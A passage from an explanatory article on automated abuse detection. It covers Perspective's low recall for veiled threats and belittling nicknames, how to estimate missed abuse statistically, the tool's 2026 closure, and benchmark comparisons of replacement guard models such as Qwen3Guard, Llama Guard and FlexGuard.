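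Better detection would therefore probably prevent few attacks. The stronger reason to catch threats is that they do harm even when no attack follows. Shannon Hiller, who directs a Princeton University project on political violence, told CBS News that fewer people may be willing to serve in public office and that officials may be afraid to meet the public. A federal judge in Seattle said that a younger lawyer with small children would now have to weigh the danger before joining the bench. In November 2025, Congress approved $203.5 million for its members' security.

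### The women-in-politics project

The leaders of a non-profit organisation that wants more women in politics reported that nearly every woman they spoke to about running for office had doubts because of online abuse. *#ContextMatters* comes from ParityBOT, a project built for that organisation.

ParityBOT used Perspective to score tweets that mentioned women candidates, and posted an encouraging message when a tweet's toxicity score passed a threshold. It ran during Canada's 2019 election and the 2020 elections in New Zealand and the United States, and analysed about 12.7 million tweets. The team raised the Canadian threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95 to avoid swamping the bot's followers. It chose 0.99 in the United States, partly because of Twitter's posting limits. That threshold flagged 12,455 American tweets, while 0.9 would have flagged 348,315. So the number of tweets the project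 counted as abusive depended partly on how many replies the bot could post.

The researchers then searched for three well-known nicknames. "Climate Barbie" was used to mock Catherine McKenna, Canada's environment minister. When Perspective scored that phrase on its own, it gave it a toxicity score of 0.06. Critics of Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, called her "Cindy" to belittle her. "Commala" deliberately distorted Kamala Harris's first name.

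| Nickname | Tweets containing it | Not flagged at 0.9 | All flagged tweets sent to the candidate | Increase in that total if the unflagged nickname tweets counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Barbie | 471 | 447 | 1,113 | 40% |
| Cindy | 685 | 661 | 2,475 | 27% |
| Commala | 589 | 575 | 97,330 | 0.6% |

The last column, calculated from the project's figures, assumes that every unflagged tweet was abusive and addressed to the candidate, which is unlikely. Some people may have used "Climate Barbie" to criticise the insult, and a tweet about "Cindy" might refer to somebody else. The tweets were also examples of belittlement, not threats. Still, Perspective left 96 per cent of them unflagged, and counting those would change McKenna's total far more than Harris's.

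Three people working on the project read 355 of the 4,575 tweets flagged in New Zealand and judged only 184 to be toxic, a precision of 52 per cent at a threshold of 0.9. The figure may be low partly because they were told to mark a tweet as toxic only if they felt quite certain. Two of the three did not mark a tweet containing the question "Are you seriously that stupid" as toxic, although it fits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. The three also agreed only weakly with each other, with a kappa of 0.22.

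The researchers could estimate precision, but nobody read a random sample of the tweets that Perspective had not flagged, so they found missed abuse only by searching for insults they already knew.

### Estimating recall from unflagged texts

A site can estimate its recall by drawing a random sample of unflagged texts and having people read them:

estimated misses = (abusive texts in the sample ÷ sample size) × all unflagged texts

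On the invented site from the start, the tool flags 100 of 10,000 comments, and moderators confirm that 90 of those 100 are abusive. They then read 500 of the 9,900 unflagged comments and find 21 abusive ones. At that rate, the tool missed an estimated 416 abusive comments (21 ÷ 500 × 9,900), so its recall is about 0.18 (90 ÷ (90 + 416)).

A different sample of 500 would give a slightly different answer. If p is the abusive share of the sample and n its size, the usual 95 per cent margin of error for that share is

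1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

Here p is 0.042 and the margin is about 0.018, so the number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 240 to 590, and recall between 13 and 27 per cent. This estimate is precise enough to show that the site misses most of the abuse.

Threats are much harder to count this way because they are rarer. If ten of the 9,900 unflagged comments are veiled threats, a sample of 500 has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none of them. When a sample of size n contains no threats, a rough upper limit for their true share is 3 ÷ n. For 500 comments that is 0.6 per cent, so the site could still have up to 59 undetected threats.

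It helps to read a larger share of the comments most likely to contain threats. Suppose readers have reported 200 of the unflagged comments. Moderators read all 200 and find six threats, then read a random 485 of the other 9,700 and find one. Each comment in the random sample represents 20 unreported comments, so the estimate is 6 + 20, or 26 threats. The estimate is still rough, because one threat more or less in the random sample would change it by 20. Reading only the reported comments would take less time, but it would show only that there were at least six threats.

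In a study of violent posts about American officials, Doctor and colleagues checked their models against 700 posts they had labelled by hand. The models wrongly flagged two posts and missed two violent ones. The reported F1 of 0.80 implies that the models correctly identified eight violent posts, so the recall of 80 per cent is based on only ten. The true recall could plausibly be anywhere between about 44 and 97 per cent.

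The recall of 0.8 covers only posts that contained one of the violent keywords. If the keyword search had found half of all the violent posts, the recall of the whole procedure would be 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent. To measure the search's recall, someone would have to read posts that mention the officials but contain none of the keywords.

### What misses do to research

Hartmann and colleagues sorted the 241 papers in their review by purpose.

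| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing it with other abuse detectors | 83 |
| Testing or grading language models | 61 |
| Studying online discourse | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticising the tool itself | 18 |

These are minimum counts, because the team could not retrieve 57 of the papers it sought. One researcher assigned the categories. A language model used as a check produced the same category in about 80 per cent of cases, and the researcher reconsidered the rest.

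In the 111 papers that studied discourse or graded language models, Perspective's output was the measurement, so its misses became part of the findings. With recall r, false positive rate f and prevalence π, the share of texts that the tool flags is

r × π + f × (1 − π)

On ToxiGen, Perspective had a recall of 24.6 per cent and a false positive rate of 1.2 per cent. At those rates, if 10 per cent of a platform's posts were hateful, the tool would flag only 3.5 per cent of all posts, and hateful posts would seem about a third as common as they were. But if 1 per cent were hateful, it would flag 1.4 per cent, which overstates the problem. Low recall makes hateful posts seem too rare only when missed posts outnumber wrongly flagged ones, which happens here once more than about 1.6 per cent of posts are hateful.

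The tools are more likely to understate a language model's abuse, since researchers often give models prompts chosen to provoke it. Suppose a model writes 100 openly abusive texts. Perspective would flag 79 of them at the 2025 audit's recall of 79 per cent for overt abuse. If the developer then retrains the model and it writes 20 openly abusive texts and 80 veiled ones, Perspective would flag about 36, given the same recall for overt abuse and 25 per cent for veiled abuse. The developer would report that abuse had fallen by more than half, although the model still wrote 100 abusive texts and people in the groups it demeaned would still read them.

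Hartmann and colleagues point to a further problem when researchers use Perspective both to label training data and to grade the resulting models. If Perspective gives veiled threats low scores, a new detector that learns to ignore them is graded as correct, while one that catches them is marked down. Researchers who choose the detector with the best grade may therefore choose one that repeats Perspective's misses.

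Comparisons between groups can fail even when the tool treats every text the same way. Suppose two politicians each receive 1,000 abusive messages. The first receives 800 open and 200 veiled messages, and the second receives 300 open and 700 veiled. With the same recall rates as before, Perspective would flag 682 of the first politician's messages and 412 of the second's. A researcher would conclude that the first received about 65 per cent more abuse. Comparisons over time can fail too, because the count can fall while the abuse continues if users learn to avoid the words that get their posts removed.

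A researcher can correct the totals by subtracting the false positive rate, f, from the flagged share and dividing the result by r − f, where r is recall. But the correction requires both rates for each group, and people have to read unflagged texts to measure recall.

The keyword study may have a similar weakness. It found that 56 per cent of the violent posts targeted Republicans and 42 per cent targeted Democrats, and Trump alone accounted for 47 per cent. Doctor and colleagues found that their model identified targets about equally well for both parties, but they checked only posts that the search had found and the models had classed as violent. If threats against one party are more often phrased in coded language, the search would have missed more of them.

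### The case for a cautious tool

Even with low recall, a tool can save moderators a lot of work. On the invented site, moderators who read the 100 flagged comments find 90 abusive ones. With 5 per cent of all comments abusive, they would have to read about 1,800 random comments to find as many. If the software holds back open insults before anyone sees them, the people targeted benefit too. A site that can't afford more moderators may reasonably prefer catching 18 per cent of the abuse to catching almost none, and Perspective is free to use until it closes.

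Perspective also helped the New York Times open more articles to comments, and its warnings led many of McClatchy's users to reword theirs. Hartmann and colleagues concede that their review concentrates on documented faults and may not reflect where Perspective worked well. They add that the evidence against it is unusually extensive because Jigsaw published so much about the tool, and that this doesn't make it worse than rivals that nobody can inspect.

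But neither publisher's result shows how much abuse the tool missed. If the tool lets a site open three times as many articles to comments and nothing else changes, three times as much undetected abuse will appear. Moderators could use the time they save to read a sample of the unflagged comments. Removing other people's insults does little for someone who receives a veiled threat. That person still needs a way to report the message to someone who will read it in context.

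## Do the tools replacing Perspective miss less?

Most of the replacements probably miss less abuse than Perspective, but they vary so much that a site could switch to one that misses more. Language models missed far fewer of ThreatCore's threats than Perspective did, though they also flagged far more harmless texts. In a 2026 test of safety filters, one openly available model caught 85 per cent of the hate speech and another caught 3 per cent.

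### The closure and what survives it

Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone toxicity tool and because its own mission has shifted to other problems. Its closure notice includes no figures for the fall in demand. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026, and it won't help customers move to another tool.

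Perspective will keep returning scores until 31 December 2026. After that, a site that hasn't switched might publish every comment unchecked or hold every comment for a moderator, depending on how its software handles a missing score.

Hartmann and colleagues' archive contains scores for 5.9 million texts but not the texts. A researcher has to download each original dataset and match its records to the scores. Some of those records come from social networks and may no longer be accessible. Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to use the archive only as a fixed point for comparing new tools with Perspective, and to use human labels as the standard wherever possible.

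They also ask Jigsaw to release its models and rating guidelines, or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it. Meta set a precedent in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, its platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons instead of shutting it down.

### What sites can switch to

Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, is the closest to a direct replacement for Perspective. Its developers trained it on comments that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so it uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and probably makes many of the same errors. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

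OpenAI's moderation endpoint also returns scores, so a site can still choose a threshold, but it can't change the thirteen categories. Hartmann and colleagues add that customers call the model by a single name, "omni-moderation-latest", and that OpenAI may change the model behind that name. A site's threshold could therefore go out of date without warning, as happened to Perspective's customers.

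Guard models are language models trained to judge whether a text breaks a set of rules. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and nobody else can alter or withdraw a site's copy. The site can supply its own written policy with each text, which makes the model more flexible than a fixed list of categories. But the definition of abuse then depends on whoever writes the policy, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that people track versions of these instructions no better than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. In their view, no available classifier both has a fixed, citable version and states clearly what it measures and where that definition stops applying.

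A site can also have a general language model apply its policy. Discourse staff recommended this approach to users of its Perspective plug-in, through a separate AI plug-in with similar toxicity detection, more flexibility and lower costs, although Perspective itself was free.

A written policy could help the model catch veiled threats by describing them. A site might tell the model to flag any message hinting that the writer knows where someone lives or where their children go to school. The site could also give the model the earlier messages in the conversation, which Perspective never used. The model would still lack any context that only the recipient remembers.

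### How much do they catch?

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 24 systems, not including Perspective, on 1,400 prompts of the kind people send to chatbots. The set has 300 harmless prompts and 100 for each of 11 types of harm. The researchers wrote some of the harmful prompts, took others from existing datasets and generated the rest with a language model. They left out borderline cases and ran almost every system five times.

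| System | All harmful prompts caught | Hate speech caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 94.9% | 85% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 75% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 91% | 1.7% |
| PolyGuard, Qwen version | 92.9% | 82% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 83% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | 64% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 74.1% | 76% | 2.3% |
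| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 62% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 42% | 2.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 3% | 0.0% |

ShieldGemma flagged none of the harmless prompts but missed 97 of the 100 hateful ones. Perspective also erred towards missing hate speech on ToxiGen, but much less severely. The test used a small version of ShieldGemma, and the results don't show whether a lower threshold would have helped. Llama Guard missed more than half of the hate speech. A site that chose either model because a large company built it could let through a lot of abuse.

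OpenAI's endpoint did well on some types of harm and badly on others.

| Type of harm | Caught by omni-moderation | Caught by Qwen3Guard 8B, strict |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 95% | 98% |
| Harm to minors | 95% | 99% |
| Cyber attacks | 90% | 99% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 88% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 87% | 91% |
| Other illegal activities | 84% | 98% |
| Hate speech | 76% | 85% |
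| Sexual content | 68% | 100% |
| Cheating, plagiarism and spam | 47% | 88% |
| Invasion of privacy | 46% | 93% |
| Scams and manipulation | 38% | 93% |

The endpoint's fixed categories probably explain the lowest figures, since a service is unlikely to flag a request for help with plagiarism if none of its categories covers plagiarism. A newspaper filtering comments may not care about plagiarism, but it should care more about privacy, a category that includes stalking and publishing someone's personal details.

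The hate speech figures are the most useful for comment sections, because most of the hate speech prompts are statements instead of requests. One claims that wheelchair users are only pretending to be disabled, which is hateful but contains no slur. OpenAI's endpoint caught 76 per cent of these prompts, compared with a little under half of the implicit hate in the 2025 audit. The endpoint may have improved, but the BELLS-O prompts are easier, because the researchers kept only clear cases. With 100 prompts, the true rate could be from 67 to 83 per cent.

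The 95 per cent for physical harm is weak evidence about threats, because that category consists of requests for help with violence, such as how to break someone's eardrum. Someone sending a threat isn't asking the software for anything, and a veiled threat wouldn't mention the violence. ThreatCore remains the better guide to how language models handle such messages.

Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but with so few prompts its true false positive rate could be as high as 1.3 per cent. At that rate, only about 42 per cent of its flags would be correct on a site where 1 per cent of texts are abusive. The harmless prompts were also easy, everyday requests. HateCheck includes harmless texts that resemble hate speech, and Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard each flagged at least a quarter of those.

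Waibl and colleagues found and reduced a bias that could affect other tests that use machine-written texts. In their first run, the small Ministral model caught about 97 per cent of the harmful prompts, suspiciously more than any other system. A related model, also made by Mistral, had written 380 of those prompts. After another model reworded them, Ministral's rate fell to 94 per cent. Only those 380 prompts had changed, so its rate on them must have fallen by roughly nine percentage points. No other system's result changed much.

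### Setting strictness without a score

A guard model usually gives its verdict as a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe", so there is no obvious threshold to move. But a site that runs an open model can recover a score. Before choosing a word, the model assigns each possible word a number called a logit, written z here. The probability of "unsafe" compared with "safe" is

p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) ÷ [e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe)]

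Suppose the logit is 1 for "unsafe" and 3 for "safe". The probability of "unsafe" is then 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 20.1), or 0.12. The model would answer "safe", but a site with a threshold of 0.1 would flag the text. This number measures the model's confidence in a word, so the site would need to calibrate it on its own comments, as it would with Perspective's scores.

Some models, such as Qwen3Guard, can also label a text "controversial" and leave the site to decide what to do with it. In BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard caught 94.9 per cent of harmful prompts when controversial ones were counted as harmful, the figure shown in the table, but only 82.3 per cent when they were let through. The difference is about 139 of the 1,100 harmful prompts. A site with moderators could send them the controversial texts, much as it might have sent them texts with mid-range Perspective scores.

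The wording of the instructions given to a general language model partly determines how readily it flags a prompt, as a threshold does for a scoring tool. Waibl and colleagues tried three sets of instructions. The shortest asked only whether the prompt was harmful. A longer one told the model that it was a content moderation system and asked whether answering the prompt would break typical usage policies. The longest added the 11 categories of harm. The table shows the share of all 1,400 prompts that each model classified correctly.

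| Model | Short instructions | Longer instructions | Longer, with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.2 flagged at most one harmless prompt under any of the three sets of instructions, so almost all its errors were misses. Its recall works out at about 92 per cent with the short instructions and 82 per cent with the longer, more careful-sounding ones, which more than doubled its misses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by ten points with the same change. The main comparison used the short instructions for every general model, so it understates what Claude can do. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, but nobody can tell in advance whether a new paragraph in a policy will make a model stricter, so a site has to test every change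 on labelled comments.

### When the rules change

A site may also want to change how much it tolerates, for example by allowing mild insults but still removing serious abuse. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for this called FlexBench, which contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompts paired with a chatbot's reply. Annotators placed each item in one of five levels, from benign to extreme. Under strict rules, a model should flag everything except benign items. Moderate rules also allow low-risk items, and loose rules allow everything below high risk.

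No model tested did equally well under all three sets of rules. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 was 19.2 per cent lower under the loose rules than under the strict rules, where it did best. The gap between best and worst results was 15.7 per cent for BingoGuard, another guard model, and just over 8 per cent for GPT-5. The team tuned a separate threshold for the open models under each set of rules, so poorly chosen thresholds don't explain their gaps. GPT-5 received written rules instead of a tuned threshold.

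Part of the drop may arise because F1 falls when fewer items are forbidden, even if the model's error rates stay the same. Half of the items are benign and the other four levels are the same size, so half of the items break the strict rules but only a quarter break the loose ones. A model that caught 90 per cent of the forbidden items and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the rest under both sets of rules would have an F1 of 0.90 under the strict rules and 0.82 under the loose ones. This effect alone could produce a difference like GPT-5's. Qwen3Guard's larger drop probably also reflects real trouble in separating mild harm from serious harm, a distinction that learning only "safe" and "unsafe" does little to teach.

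Ding and colleagues therefore trained their own model, FlexGuard, to return a risk score from 0 to 100. The suggested thresholds are 20 for strict rules, 40 for moderate ones and 60 for loose ones. Unlike Perspective's score, FlexGuard's is meant to show how serious the harm is. That makes it better suited to a threshold, because a site that raises its threshold should stop flagging the mildest cases first.

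To get training scores, the team had a strong language model grade existing examples against written criteria. They then shifted any score that conflicted with the example's original safe or unsafe label, by squeezing the scores for safe and unsafe examples into separate ranges. FlexGuard first learned to imitate the graded examples, including the reasons for each grade. In a second stage, it practised on examples and received a reward for each answer:

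reward = 2 − 4 × (error in the score ÷ largest possible error) + 1 for the right category, or − 1 for the wrong one

If the correct score is 70, the largest possible error is 70, because the model could answer 0. An answer of 60 in the right category earns 2 − 4 × (10 ÷ 70) + 1, or about 2.4 out of a maximum of 3. Close answers therefore earn more than distant ones, which a simple right-or-wrong reward would not ensure.

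Ding and colleagues report that FlexGuard was more accurate than existing models and that its accuracy varied less as the rules changed. But FlexGuard had an advantage on the FlexBench test because it was trained with the same kind of five-level criteria that annotators used to label the prompts. Those labels were also hard to get right. A language model proposed each label before people checked it, and the model and the people agreed on only about 70 per cent of the prompts.

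FlexGuard's approach may not suit veiled threats, because its criteria for severity include how clear the writer's intent is, and people who make veiled threats keep their intent unclear on purpose. A model that follows such criteria could give "Nice house. Shame if something happened to it" a low score even if it recognises the threat. A site could try to prevent this by writing criteria that rate a threat by its likely effect on the recipient.

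### Speed, cost and reliability

Perspective returned a score in about 0.1 seconds. In BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per prompt, OpenAI's endpoint took 0.34 and GPT-5.2 took just over a second. Specialised systems were typically about five times as fast as general models. A one-second delay could matter in a fast-moving game chat, though it hardly matters to someone commenting on a news article.

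At the prices in the study, a site with 10,000 comments a day would pay about $5 a day for GPT-5.2 if its comments were about as long as the study's prompts. Qwen3Guard would cost about $1.30 a day if the site processed comments one at a time, or about 4 cents in batches, provided the site paid for hardware only while the model was running. Most newspapers could afford any of these. At Perspective's scale of almost two billion requests a day, GPT-5.2 would cost about a million dollars a day, so cost still limits what the largest platforms can run on every message.

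General models can also fail to give a verdict. The smaller gpt-oss-20b returned no usable answer for about a fifth of the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for about 2 per cent. The site's software must then either publish or hold such comments. Results can vary between runs. With the same short instructions, GPT-5.2 caught about 92 per cent of the harmful prompts in the trial of instructions but averaged 89.5 per cent in the main test. All of these models are behind the best available in December 2026, so their accuracy and prices are already dated.

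Published evidence from working moderation systems is thin. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and surveys of language models in moderation and found that only four reported anything on speed, cost or efficiency. It also found little research on appeals or on how well models work as abuse changes over time. One person chose and classified the sources, and the collection ended in May 2026. Still, companies have an obvious reason to publish little, since details of their defences would help people get round them.

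### The argument over language models in moderation

Large platforms are making the same change as Perspective's customers. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Its *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* accepts that language models help Meta moderate more content, but warns of bias and hallucinations (false output). The Board is also concerned that models not designed around human rights could in effect determine what people may say. It wants companies to regularly audit the models' actual performance and retrain them with human involvement.

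In October 2026, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research that will lead to guidance for the whole industry. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, responded with a public comment about the abuse that models might miss. One of its examples is an AI-generated Instagram video in which Hitler dances in front of Auschwitz. The on-screen text reads "- 6 million", followed by a juice box emoji, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A tool given only that text would have just a number and an emoji to score. CyberWell also mentions abuse in usernames and audio, which a filter for written comments would never receive. The comment gives examples but doesn't measure how often language models miss such posts.

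Digital rights groups worry more about wrong removals. According to leaked documents cited in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), Meta's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77 per cent of the time and also failed to detect hate speech in many cases. The figure most likely means that 77 per cent of the deletions were wrong (a precision of 23 per cent), not that Meta deleted 77 per cent of all harmless Arabic posts.

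York and McSherry's article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) makes eight recommendations. It says companies should use automation to help human moderators instead of replacing them, disclose when they use it, and audit it for bias, especially in languages with little training data. Companies should also hold outside suppliers to the same standards, which would cover a newspaper that rents a moderation model. Lawmakers should avoid rules that force platforms to automate. An earlier EFF post in the series says AI could become precise enough to reduce wrongful removals, but that the "jury is still out".

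Meeting the demand for human involvement will be expensive. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report on language models and civic freedoms, calls human moderators vital for understanding context but notes that their work is costly, hard to expand and often psychologically harmful. Platforms have also been cutting moderation staff since 2024, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

EFF's proposals would help people whose posts a tool wrongly removes more than people who receive abuse it misses. York and McSherry want users to be able to appeal to a human moderator when a platform takes down their content. Someone who receives a veiled threat has had nothing taken down, so they couldn't use that right to challenge the tool's failure to flag the threat.
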